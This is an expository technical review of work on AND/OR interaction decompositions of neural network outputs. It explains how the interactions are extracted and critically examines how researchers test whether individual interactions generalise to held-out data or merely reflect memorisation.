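# Separating generalisable from non-generalisable interactions in trained neural networks

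## What an interaction is and what it means for one to generalise

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the examples in a training set. To check whether it also works on other examples, its developers score it on a test set not used in training, and if it does well they say that it generalises. A network can reach a low training error by learning regularities that hold for the task at large, such as the shape of a beak in pictures of birds. In practice, it usually also lowers that error by fitting accidents of the training examples, such as a smudge on one photograph, a wrongly labelled sentence, or a fence behind three of the animals.

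A network that fits such accidents is overfitting. In the extreme case, called memorisation, it reproduces the right answers for individual training examples without learning any rule that would work for others. The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct answers, and the loss gap is the test loss minus the training loss. A growing gap is the standard sign of overfitting. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an example in small networks deliberately pushed towards complicated patterns. Their training loss approached zero while their loss on held-out examples climbed steeply and their accuracy on those examples stalled at a low level. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) uses the gap to divide a training run roughly into a learning phase, while the gap stays small,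 and an overfitting phase, which starts when the gap begins to widen.

Accuracy and loss each reduce a network's performance to a single total. In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to treating generalisation as one holistic property. They deleted parameters step by step from ResNet-56, an image classifier, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy stayed at around 92.1% until 14.6% of the parameters were gone, then fell to about 10.3%, roughly chance for ten classes, by the time 39.7% were gone. The accuracy curve shows where the network collapsed, but not what it lost there or what it had already lost while accuracy was steady. To find out, they break the network's output on each input into pieces, called interactions, and check which ones carry over to new data. Most of the work on this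 idea comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### Masking and the score

Researchers find interactions by masking parts of an input and measuring how the output changes. They first divide the input into n variables of their choosing, such as patches of an image, words or phrases of a sentence, or parts of a scanned object. Masking a variable means replacing it with a fixed value meant to carry no information. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the variable's mean over all samples, while work on language models uses a special embedding (the vector that stands for a word inside the model). Each variable is either visible or masked, so an input has 2ⁿ masked states, or 1,024 when n is ten.

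The method also needs the output as a single number. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, take the log-odds of the correct class:

v(x) = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class for input x. For a language model, p is the probability of a chosen next word or token. The score is 0 when p is one half, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about −2.2 when p is 0.1. Unlike a probability, the score has no upper limit, so it is more natural to split into contributions that add up.

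### AND and OR interactions

An interaction is a set of input variables that changes the network's score by a fixed amount on a given input, either when all of them are visible (an AND interaction) or when at least one is (an OR interaction). This signed amount is called the interaction effect. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) illustrates an AND interaction with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down". A network that has learned the phrase adds the interaction effect to its score only when all three words are visible, so masking any one of them removes the whole effect.

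Write v(T) for the score when only the variables in T are visible and the rest are masked. The AND effect of a set S is then

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. Game theorists know this quantity as the Harsanyi dividend. For a pair of variables it takes the score with both visible, subtracts the score with each one alone, and adds back the score with neither. What remains is the part of the score that no smaller group accounts for.

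For example, a network with two input variables might have the scores v(nothing) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0.5 and v(1,2) = 3. The effect of variable 1 alone is 1 − 0 = 1, and that of variable 2 is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The effect of the pair is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The three effects add up to 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3, the score on the full input. Without the interaction between the two variables, that score would be 1.5, a probability of about 82%. The interaction raises it to 3, or about 95%.

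OR interactions cover evidence that is redundant. In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to push the verdict towards the negative, and the effect vanishes only when both are masked. With N for the set of all the variables, the formula for a non-empty S is

I_or(S) = − Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(N without T), again summed over every subset T of S.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR interaction is a special AND interaction with the masked and visible states swapped. In the movie example, the effect disappears only when "boring" and "disappointing" are both masked, which is an AND condition on the masked words.

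This kinship has an awkward consequence, and the two-variable network is enough to expose it. Put the same four scores through the OR formula and the effects come out as 2.5 for variable 1, 2 for variable 2 and −1.5 for the pair. Both readings reproduce every masked state exactly:

| Visible variables | Score v | AND effects present | OR effects present |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | none |
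| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 − 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 | 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 |

So we can't tell from the scores alone whether the pair adds 1.5 through synergy or takes away 1.5 through redundancy. In practice, researchers split the score into an AND part and an OR part and look for the split with the smallest sum of absolute effects. Here the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 for the pure AND reading and 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 6 for the pure OR reading, so the AND reading is the better of the two by this measure.

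Interactions in real networks have effects of similar size. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a language model in which the words "strong" and "spatial" form an AND interaction that adds 0.87 to the score for the next word "variation". On the log-odds scale, this multiplies the odds of that word by about 2.4. The paper also reports an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" that subtracts 0.53 from the score for "rules", which cuts the odds of that word by about two fifths.

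The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, |S|, and measures its complexity for the network. The pair in the worked example has order 2, and "take it easy" has order 3. Complexity for a person may differ. Zhou and colleagues give the example that people recognise a small ball and a large ball in an image equally easily, but the large ball covers many more pixels, and a network has to check all of them.

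An interaction is salient when the absolute size of its effect exceeds a threshold τ, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% of the largest effect on the input. Few interactions are salient. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided each input into nine or ten variables, which allows up to 2,048 effects, and found that the average number of salient ones ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 depending on the model. Zhou and colleagues call the non-salient interactions "noisy patterns", a confusing label because it refers to effects close to zero, not to memorised noise. Interactions that fit accidents of the training set can have large effects, and those that do are the ones that matter here.

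### Generalisation, one effect at a time

If a network's output is a sum of effects, researchers can study its generalisation effect by effect. He et al. explain this with a hypothetical bird classifier. Suppose it has an AND interaction between two regions of a photograph, one with red features and one with a long beak. If the pair appears in both training and test photographs, and raises the score for "flamingo" in both, the interaction generalises. Now suppose the classifier also has an interaction between the beak and a clump of reeds that appears in two training photographs. This interaction lowers the training loss on those two photographs but is of no use on any others. Both interactions enter the sum in the same way, and both lower the training loss.

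The pruning experiment shows that examining interactions can reveal changes in a network that its accuracy does not. Li and colleagues found that pruning had already removed more than half of the interactions of order 4 and above while the accuracy curve was still flat. The network had changed considerably, but the terms removed from the sum had little effect on its accuracy.

He and colleagues go further and claim that the generalisation power of the interactions determines that of the whole network. The arithmetic alone cannot establish this, because the effects in the worked example would have summed correctly for any four starting scores, including those of a network with random parameters. Li and Zhang (2023), from the same group, warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum. They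 argue that if the effects reflect something the network learned, a few should dominate, the same ones should recur across samples of a category and across networks trained for the same task, and each should push consistently towards one class. They found this in most of their experiments on tables, images and 3D scans, but concede that they could not prove it and that it fails in some extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues also accept that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of what a network does.

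In this literature, transfer is therefore both the evidence that interactions are real and the criterion for sorting good ones from bad. An interaction that fails to transfer could be something the network memorised or a by-product of the decomposition, and the failure alone does not show which.

### Three questions behind one word

"Generalisable" can mean that an interaction recurs on new samples, that it appears in a network trained on other data, or that different networks share it.

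Zhou and colleagues say that an interaction that is frequent in training samples generalises if it is also frequent in test samples. This is closest to the everyday meaning of the word, but it requires each variable to stand for the same thing in every sample. Zhang and colleagues ensured this by hand when they studied how often interactions recur within a category. They marked nine facial parts on each of 50 photographs of people with eyeglasses, and the 100 most frequent interactions covered an average of 83.0% of the salient ones in a photograph. The figure was 68.7% for scans of motorbikes. Neither figure compares training samples with test samples, so they show that interactions recur, but not whether they also recur in unseen data. He and colleagues point out that testing this for text would mean searching many test sentences for the same combination of words, which is impractical.

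They therefore hold the input fixed and change the network. They train a reference network on the test samples only, feed it the same input as the target network (the one under study), and count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks with the same sign. Recent papers from the group mostly use "generalisable" in this sense. When Zhang and colleagues split a set of training images into two equal halves and trained one classifier on each, 42.7% of the positive interaction effect and 31.6% of the negative effect in the target network met this criterion. A weakness of these shares, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that a reference network need not learn every pattern its data would support. An interaction can fail the criterion because the reference network solved the same problem in another way.

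Lou and colleagues compare language models from different families, such as Qwen and LLaMA, on the same prompt. Like He and colleagues, they count an interaction as shared if it is salient in both models with the same sign. However, He and colleagues' reference network learned from held-out samples alone, whereas two language models may well have trained on much of the same text. Agreement between language models makes it less likely that an interaction is a quirk of one model, but it is weaker evidence that the interaction holds outside the data they have in common. Lou and colleagues describe non-shared interactions as usually overfitted, but they infer this without a held-out test.

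An interaction can meet all three criteria and still depend on a coincidence in the data. If every flamingo in a collection of photographs came from one zoo, red plumage next to a green railing would recur in the test pictures. A reference network trained on those pictures could learn the combination, and so could any other classifier trained on the collection, but it would not help them recognise a flamingo photographed in the wild.

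## Extracting the interactions from a trained network

To extract the interactions on one input, researchers choose about ten variables, decide what a masked variable looks like, and record the network's score for every combination of visible and masked variables. They then search for the AND and OR effects that reproduce these scores with the smallest total effect, and discard effects below a threshold. Different choices at each step can produce different interactions from the same network.

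### Choosing the variables

The number of masked inputs doubles with each added variable, so ten variables require 1,024 runs, twenty require about a million, and thirty about a billion. A photograph or a paragraph has far more than ten parts, so researchers have to leave most of them out.

Zhang and colleagues start from an early feature map of an image classifier, the grid of values that its first layers compute from the picture. They divide it into 5 × 5 blocks and use the ten with the largest average activation. Li and colleagues choose ten of 49 or 64 patches with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues pick ten patches at random. For language models, Zhang and colleagues select meaningful phrases by hand, whereas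 Li and colleagues draw ten words at random after excluding very common ones.

In the image experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the unselected blocks stay visible in every masked state, so an interaction between two parts of an image can look like the effect of one part. Suppose a classifier responds to red plumage and a long beak together, and only the plumage is among the ten variables. Because the beak is always visible, masking the plumage removes the whole effect, which is then attributed to the plumage alone.

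Grouping words into one variable can also change an interaction's order. "Take it easy" has order 3 if each word is a variable and order 1 if the whole phrase is one variable. Order therefore depends partly on how researchers divide the input into variables, although they treat it as a property of what the network has learned and use it to predict which interactions will generalise.

### Choosing the masking value

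Cheng and colleagues replace a masked image patch with the average pixel colour across all images, and a masked word with a special mask token. Zhang and colleagues mask images inside the network, by overwriting a block of the feature map with a fixed vector. Earlier layers have already mixed neighbouring pixels, so some information about the block can survive in the blocks around it. For 3D scans, Zhang and colleagues move all the points of a masked part to the centre of the object.

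The two-variable network from the previous section shows how much the masking value matters. Its scores were 0 with nothing visible, 1 and 0.5 with one variable visible, and 3 with both, which gave AND effects of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. If another masking value raised the score with nothing visible to 0.4 and left the other scores alone, the effects would become 0.6, 0.1 and 1.9, because that score enters the formula for all three. In practice, a new masking value can change every score except that of the full input.

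Masked inputs also differ from anything in the training data. Of the 1,024 inputs in a typical extraction, only one is a natural photograph or sentence. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, argue that objects in real life are often partly hidden, so a well-trained network should cope with masking. This is reasonable for a bird partly hidden by a branch, but less so for one partly covered by seven grey squares. Part of the score may therefore be a reaction to the squares. If two networks react to them differently, an interaction can appear in one but not the other, even if neither has memorised anything.

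Evidence from sparsity can also be circular. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that used the sparsity of interactions to define the best masking value for computing Shapley values, a standard measure of the importance of single variables. This makes explanations concise, but sparsity is weaker evidence about a network if the researcher chose the masking value to produce it.

### From scores to effects

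With the scores recorded, the method splits each one into a part for AND interactions to explain and a part for OR interactions. For every set T of visible variables,

u_and(T) = 0.5 · v(T) + γ(T)

u_or(T) = 0.5 · v(T) − γ(T)

where γ(T) is an adjustable number. The two parts always add up to v(T). The effects then follow from the formulas in the previous section, with u_and in place of v for the AND effects and u_or in place of v for the OR effects. According to the matching theorem, these effects reproduce the score of every masked input exactly:

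v(T) = v(nothing visible) + the sum of I_and(S) over every non-empty S that lies inside T + the sum of I_or(S) over every S that shares at least one variable with T.

The AND half of the proof adds up I_and(S) over all subsets S of T. For any smaller set L inside T, u_and(L) appears in this sum once for every S that contains L and lies inside T, with a sign that alternates with the size of S. If T has d more variables than L, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^d, which is zero, so only u_and(T) remains. For the OR half, Li and colleagues do a similar count over the sets that overlap with T.

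This proof works for any scores, trained network or not, and for any values of γ. There are therefore infinitely many exact decompositions, and researchers still have to pick one. They choose the γ that minimises

Σ |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

over all sets S. This is similar to LASSO, a statistical method that penalises the sum of absolute values and thereby pushes many of them to zero.

The smallest total need not belong to a single decomposition. In the two-variable network, no decomposition can have a total below 3, because the effects have to add up to 3 on the full input. The pure AND reading reaches this minimum, but so does the mixed one below:

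| | Variable 1 alone | Variable 2 alone | Pair, AND | Pair, OR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure AND reading | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed reading | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |

Both reproduce all four scores with three non-zero effects, so the search does not favour either. In one, the variables only reinforce each other, while in the other they are also partly redundant.

The same thing happens in real networks. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran the search twice on one BERT language model and one sentence, starting from different values of γ. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%, and the five strongest differed too. The objective is a sum of absolute values of expressions that are linear in γ, so it is convex and has no local minimum worse than its global one. Chen and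 colleagues' explanation, that local minima caused the difference, therefore can't be quite right. The two runs must have reached different points with the same total, as in the table, or stopped too early.

If two extractions from the same network agree on only 21% of interactions, a mismatch between interactions extracted separately from a target network and a reference network is weak evidence of memorisation. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues extract interactions from several networks at once and favour those that the networks share.

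### Noise and the threshold

Small irregularities in the scores cause large errors in the high-order effects, because an AND effect of order k combines 2^k scores. Chen and colleagues prove that if each score contains independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect has variance 2^k · σ². The typical error is therefore twice that of a single score at order 2, and 16 times at order 8. Some high-order interactions that don't recur in another network may just be amplified noise.

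To limit this, the search may adjust each score slightly before splitting it. Li and colleagues allow a correction of up to 2% of |v(x) − v(masked x)|, the difference between the scores of the full input and the fully masked one. Zhang and colleagues use a constraint instead, minimising the total effect while keeping the reconstructed score within ε of the network's score for every masked input, where ε is 0.02 times the average of |v(x) − v(masked x)| over the samples. Because each score can move by up to ε, the search can remove many small effects, so part of the resulting sparsity comes from the tolerance.

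The last step is to discard the interactions that are not salient. Zhang and colleagues reuse ε as the threshold, and Cheng and colleagues also use 0.02 times an average output change. Ren and colleagues and Chen and colleagues instead use 5% of the largest effect on the input, as Zhou and colleagues did. The two thresholds can differ widely when effects cancel. Suppose an input has effects of +6 and −5, while the average output change across samples is 3. The threshold is 0.06 under the first rule and 0.3 under the second, so an effect of 0.1 is salient only under the first. Counts of salient interactions from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

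### How few interactions are enough

Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, language models on 100 sentences, and a classifier of 3D scans. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, out of up to 2,048 possible effects. The averages stayed fairly stable across model sizes, including Qwen2.5 language models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

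They then kept only the 100 strongest effects for each input, added a constant to make up for the rest, and compared the result with the network's score on every masked input. The reconstruction accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997), so about 5% of the possible effects are enough to summarise the scores almost perfectly. This doesn't test prediction, because they had computed the effects from the same scores. R² also doesn't measure the fidelity of the salient interactions alone, because 100 is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models. In the sparsest model, around 90 of the 100 effects would have been below the threshold.

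An outside group from Berkeley and Santa Barbara has confirmed the basic pattern in *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024). They computed all the AND effects for about 20 variables in each of three models: a BERT model that judges sentiment, a BERT model that answers multiple-choice questions, and an ensemble of decision trees that diagnoses breast cancer. In each case, a few thousand effects out of about a million brought R² close to 1, and low-order effects usually accounted for most of the fit.

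Their result supports the claim of sparsity, but decision trees produced the same pattern, so sparsity is not a sign of anything peculiar to neural networks. The number of effects also seems to grow considerably with the number of variables. Cheng and colleagues write that n variables give on the order of n^p salient interactions, with p between 1.5 and 2. Ignoring constant factors, that is 89 to 400 interactions for 20 variables, well below the few thousand effects that Kang and colleagues counted. The comparison is loose, since Kang and colleagues used no OR interactions and counted the effects needed for a good fit, not those above a threshold. But it is a reason not to assume that the counts for ten variables would hold for a whole document.

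### Why sparsity should be expected

Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few salient AND interactions under three conditions. It must have no interactions above a certain order. Its average score must not fall as more variables become visible (monotonicity). When masking reduces the number of visible variables from m to m′, the average score must remain at least (m′/m)^p times its value with m visible, for some constant p.

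They tested three language models on 1,000 sentences with ten variables each. Monotonicity held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. They set the limit on order at nine, which excluded only the interaction of all ten variables. The proven upper bound on the number of salient interactions averaged between 184 and 293, while the models had between 29 and 51. The bound is loose, but still far below the 1,024 possible interactions.

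Sentences that violated monotonicity also had sparse interactions, but more of them than other sentences did. For the Aquila-7B model, they had 65.9 interactions on average, compared with 30.2 for the others. Ren and colleagues attribute the violations to incomplete training. Odd reactions to masked text could also produce them, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave a new version of the argument that covers OR interactions too and needs only two criteria. They keep monotonicity, and replace both the limit on order and the protection against collapse with smoothness. If v̄(k) is the average score with k variables visible, smoothness requires that

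|v̄(k+2) − 2·v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for some constant C. In other words, the average gain from revealing one more variable may not change abruptly from one step to the next.

These averages limit the number of interactions for the following reason. An AND interaction of order j is active in a fixed fraction of the masked inputs with k visible variables, whichever variables it contains. The curve of averages therefore depends only on the net effect at each order, after positive and negative effects have cancelled, and a smooth rising curve needs only a modest amount of net effect. Call this amount M, and let η be the share of the gross effect that survives cancellation. The gross effect is then M/η. Each salient interaction takes up at least ε of it, so there can be at most

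M / (η · ε)

salient interactions. To illustrate, let M be 1 and ε be 0.02. The limit is 133 when η is 0.376, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured in language models, and 500 when η is 0.1.

The paper gives no theory of how large η should be, but it reports measured values above 0.1 for over 96.6% of samples in language models and over 86.9% in image classifiers. M has no simple formula, so the paper estimates it from 10,000 artificial curves for each setting. The two criteria alone therefore don't guarantee sparsity. A network with strong cancellation could satisfy both and still have a great many interactions.

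The criteria are not necessary for sparsity either. Suppose a network's score stays at 0 until all ten variables are visible and then jumps to 1. The network has exactly one interaction, which is as sparse as possible, but the jump violates the smoothness criterion for any C below 10.

### Are these the network's own units?

Several papers from the group describe the interactions as the network's primitive inference patterns. Exact matching cannot support this description, so the argument for it depends on sparsity and transfer.

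Ren and colleagues list functions for which sparsity fails. One is parity, where the score is +1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every AND effect is then large, and the effect of all ten variables together has a size of 1,024, although the score itself is always −1 or +1. They consider such functions untypical of classification tasks because they violate monotonicity. A sparse result therefore shows that the network behaves differently from a parity function or random noise.

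But sparsity also depends on which functions are used as the basic units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes network scores with a Fourier transform, whose basic units are parity functions. The function for which all 1,024 AND effects were nonzero is a single term in this transform, while an AND interaction of order 3 becomes eight parity terms, each an eighth of its size. When most interactions involve only a few variables, a function that is sparse in one set of units will be fairly sparse in the other, and SPEX does find sparse Fourier descriptions of language models. Sparsity can therefore show that a network's behaviour on one input is simple without showing that the network computes with AND and OR.

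The researchers concede much of this. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a projection of whatever the network does onto the space of interactions, and say the result is "not fully equivalent to the true function". Ren and colleagues write that it is "still hard to say that the interaction is the ultimate explanation", and list separating generalisable from non-generalisable interactions among the problems still to solve.

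Whether interactions transfer between samples has to be tested by experiment, because sparsity doesn't imply it. Ren and colleagues try to derive transfer from sparsity by arguing that if every sample had its own set of interactions, the network would need an enormous number of them in total. But their proof limits only the number per sample, not the total over a million samples. A network that memorised its training set might have that many interactions.

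### Cheaper extraction

Exhaustive masking requires a lot of computation even for ten variables. Li and colleagues call the computation needed to extract interactions from whole images "intolerable", so they use only ten patches. Their experiments, mostly on 100 samples per model, still took four to eight hours on a machine with six data-centre GPUs.

The most direct way to save runs is to exploit sparsity. If only a few effects are non-zero, most of the masked inputs are redundant. In 2024, Kang and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm based on group testing, a technique for screening blood samples by testing them in pools. The algorithm chooses masked inputs so that each measurement gives the sum of the effects in one group of interactions. If a group contains only one non-zero effect, further masks identify its variables. The algorithm then subtracts this effect from every other group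 that contains it, which may isolate another effect, and repeats the process until none remain.

For K non-zero effects among n variables, the number of runs grows in proportion to K · n instead of 2^n. If no interaction involves more than t variables, the number grows in proportion to K · t · log n. The proofs assume that the interactions are scattered at random, that all other effects are zero or close to it, and that n is very large. Real interactions are unlikely to be scattered at random, because important words tend to take part in several interactions.

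Noise proved to be the bigger problem. In the SPEX paper a year later, Kang and colleagues report that the 2024 algorithm fails in practice because AND effects amplify noise, the weakness Chen and colleagues had quantified. The terms of the Fourier transform avoid this amplification because they are orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap. SPEX finds the important Fourier terms with an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels.

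SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, handles about 1,000 variables, enough to treat every word of a long film review as a separate variable. They checked their results on 10,000 random masks per input, a more demanding test than reproducing the scores used to compute them. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each variable separately. On a question-answering dataset, the interactions it found agreed with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

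With the settings in the paper, SPEX needs roughly 3,840 · log n runs for n variables. If the logarithm has base 2, as is usual for such codes, that is about 38,000 runs for 1,000 variables and almost 13,000 for ten. The exhaustive method needs only 1,024 runs for ten variables, and SPEX needs fewer runs than it only from about 14 variables upwards. *ProxySPEX* (2025) builds on SPEX and aims to reduce the number of runs.

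SPEX outputs parity terms, which would have to be converted into AND or OR effects before the interactions could be sorted. The conversion is simple algebra, but it multiplies a parity term's contribution to an AND effect of order k by 2^k. At order 5 that is a factor of 32, so the conversion could bring back the noise that the Fourier transform kept out.

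## Testing whether an interaction carries over to held-out data

Extracting interactions from one network on one input doesn't show which of them come from patterns that hold for the task and which come from accidents of the training set. To find out, researchers need data that the network has not seen. They can extract interactions from the same network on new samples, or train a second network on the new samples and compare the two networks' interactions on the same input.

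### Comparing training samples with test samples

Zhou and colleagues keep the network and change the samples. For each class and each order, they average the effect of every possible interaction over the training samples, do the same over the test samples, and compare the two lists of averages:

overlap = (sum of the smaller value in each pair) / (sum of the larger value in each pair)

Suppose there are two interactions, with average effects of 0.8 and 0.2 on the training samples and 0.6 and 0.4 on the test samples. The smaller values for each interaction add up to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the larger values add up to 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. It would be 1 if the training and test effects were identical.

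To handle negative effects, the method gives each interaction two entries, one for a positive average and one for the size of a negative average. An interaction that averages +0.3 on training samples and −0.3 on test samples has the entries (0.3, 0) for training and (0, 0.3) for test. These do not overlap, so a change of sign counts as a complete failure to transfer.

Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap in simple fully connected networks trained on census and television news data, and in three image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. The overlap was usually higher for low-order interactions than for high-order ones, which they take as evidence that simple interactions generalise better.

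Some of this decline would probably appear even in a network that had memorised nothing. As the previous section explained, noise in the scores influences high-order effects more than low-order ones. Averaging over many samples reduces this noise, but where the true effects are close to zero, the averages may still be mostly noise. Two long lists of independent, normally distributed noise have an overlap of about 0.17. A low overlap at high orders can therefore mean either that the network fitted its training samples too closely or that the averages contain little signal.

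Zhou and colleagues argue that complex interactions generalise poorly because they are unstable. They prove, for a simplified case, that when the input undergoes small random changes, the variance of an interaction's effect grows roughly exponentially with its order. They also tested adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to mislead the network, and found that a larger share of salient interactions changed sign at higher orders. Such fragile effects will often fail to recur on new samples, but memorisation need not be the cause.

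The overlap is also a single score for a whole group of interactions. With ten variables, all 210 possible sets of order 4 share one score per class. Suppose five interactions each have an average effect of 1 on the training samples. Four of them have the same effect on the test samples, while the fifth disappears and a new one with an effect of 1 takes its place. The smaller values add up to 4 and the larger ones to 6, so the overlap is again 0.67, even though four interactions carried over fully and one not at all, whereas both interactions in the first example carried over in part. The overlap therefore can't be used to sort individual interactions.

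Averaging can hide memorised interactions. Suppose a class has 500 training photographs, and the interaction between the beak and the reeds from the bird example adds 2 to the score on only two of them. Its average effect over the class is 0.008, too small to change the overlap noticeably.

### A dictionary of frequent interactions

Averages over samples only make sense if each variable means the same thing in every sample, which is true of a column in a census table but not of a patch in the top left corner of a photograph. For the faces and motorbikes whose parts they had marked by hand, Zhang and colleagues used a different measure. They listed the m interactions that were most often salient in a category, and called this list a dictionary. For each sample they computed the share of its salient interactions that the dictionary contained:

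ρ(m) = average over samples of |D ∩ Ω| / |Ω|

where D is the dictionary and Ω is the set of salient interactions in the sample. A photograph with 20 salient interactions, 15 of them in the dictionary, scores 75%. The figures in the first section, 83.0% for faces with eyeglasses and 68.7% for motorbikes, are average scores for dictionaries of 100 interactions. The faces come from the CelebA collection of photographs, and the motorbikes are 3D point clouds from ShapeNet.

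The dictionary lists interactions individually, so researchers can look up whether a particular one is common. But these percentages probably overstate how well interactions transfer, because Zhang and colleagues describe no separate samples for scoring the dictionary. The same photograph may therefore be used both to compile the dictionary and to score it. It would be better to compile the dictionary from training photographs and score it on test photographs.

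The small number of variables also makes high coverage easier. Nine parts give only nine single variables and 36 pairs, so a list of every possible AND and OR interaction of orders 1 and 2 would have 90 entries. If most salient interactions are of these orders, such a list would have high coverage on any object with nine parts. One way to check this is to measure how well a dictionary built from faces without glasses covers the interactions in faces with glasses. The measure also ignores signs, so an interaction counts as covered even if it raises the network's score on one photograph and lowers it on another.

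### Comparing the network with a reference network

He and colleagues wanted a test that works on one interaction at a time and doesn't require searching through many test samples. They were also dissatisfied with the existing evidence against high-order interactions. Much of it came from networks trained on wrong labels, which had stronger high-order interactions, and from inputs with added noise. Neither kind of evidence shows whether a particular interaction would carry over to new data.

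As the first section described, they train a reference network on the test samples only and compare it with the target on the same input. An interaction S is generalisable if

|I(S)| > τ, |I_ref(S)| > τ and I(S) · I_ref(S) > 0

where I(S) is its effect in the target network, I_ref(S) its effect in the reference network and τ the threshold. The last condition requires the two effects to have the same sign.

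With a threshold of 0.1, four interactions might compare as follows:

| Interaction | Effect in target | Effect in reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +0.9 | passes |
| B | +0.6 | +0.05 | fails, not salient in reference |
| C | −0.4 | +0.3 | fails, opposite sign |
| D | +0.3 | +0.2 | passes |

Two of the four interactions, A and D, pass the test, or 50% by number. He and colleagues weight interactions by strength, meaning the absolute size of their effects in the target network. A and D have a combined strength of 1.5 out of 2.5, so 60% of the total strength is generalisable.

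The reference network never saw the training samples, so it can't have learned patterns that occur only in them. If the reeds appear in only two training photographs, an interaction between beak and reeds is unlikely to appear in a reference network trained on other photographs. If the interaction between red features and a long beak does appear there, the held-out photographs probably support it too. Finding an interaction in the reference network is therefore stronger evidence than not finding it, because an interaction can be missing for many reasons.

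He et al. applied the test to four image classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), one classifier of bird species, and four language models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. In most cases, high-order interactions passed less often than low-order ones. This agrees with the overlap results, but this test evaluates each interaction individually.

The result also depends on which inputs researchers choose. The interaction between beak and reeds only shows up in photographs with reeds, so to find it they have to extract interactions from the target's own training samples. On a test photograph the roles are reversed, because the reference network has trained on it and the target has not. Studies should report the share of effects that pass on training inputs separately from the share that pass on test inputs, since the two measure different things.

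### How much passes at each order

A test set is usually smaller than the training set, so a reference network trained on it may miss patterns that the target network learned. If developers then use the sorted interactions to choose between networks, the test score is also no longer an independent check.

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by training the target and the reference, both VGG-16 image classifiers, on separate halves of the Tiny-ImageNet training set. They do not use the official test images. But the target learns from half the usual data, so it probably overfits more than a normal VGG-16 would.

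At order 1, more than 70% of the interaction effect was generalisable, measured by strength as in the example above. By order 6, the share had fallen to 32.75%. Over all orders, the generalisable share was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones.

More than half of the total effect fails the test. But the test can reject genuine patterns and accept meaningless ones, and the rate of each error varies with the order of the interaction, so we can't conclude that the classifier memorised more than half of what it computes.

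### Why a genuine pattern can fail

The first problem is that the generalisable share depends on the threshold, even when the networks and their effects stay the same. In the example, interaction B had the right sign but failed because its effect in the reference network was 0.05. With a threshold of 0.04, B would pass and the share would rise from 60% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.25, D would fail as well and the share would drop to 48%.

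The threshold also doesn't measure how closely the effects agree. An interaction with an effect of 5 in the target and 0.11 in the reference passes, and its full effect of 5 counts as generalisable. The overlap measure instead counts only the part of each effect that the reference shares. This gives 0.9 for A, 0.05 for B, 0 for C and 0.2 for D, or 46% of the total. Small differences around a threshold also no longer determine whether an effect counts.

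Differences in confidence between networks can also cause failures. The log-odds score has no upper limit, so a more confident network tends to have larger effects. If every effect in the reference network were half as large, D would fall to exactly 0.1 and fail, even though the relative importance of the four interactions had not changed. Setting each network's threshold in proportion to its own range of scores reduces this problem.

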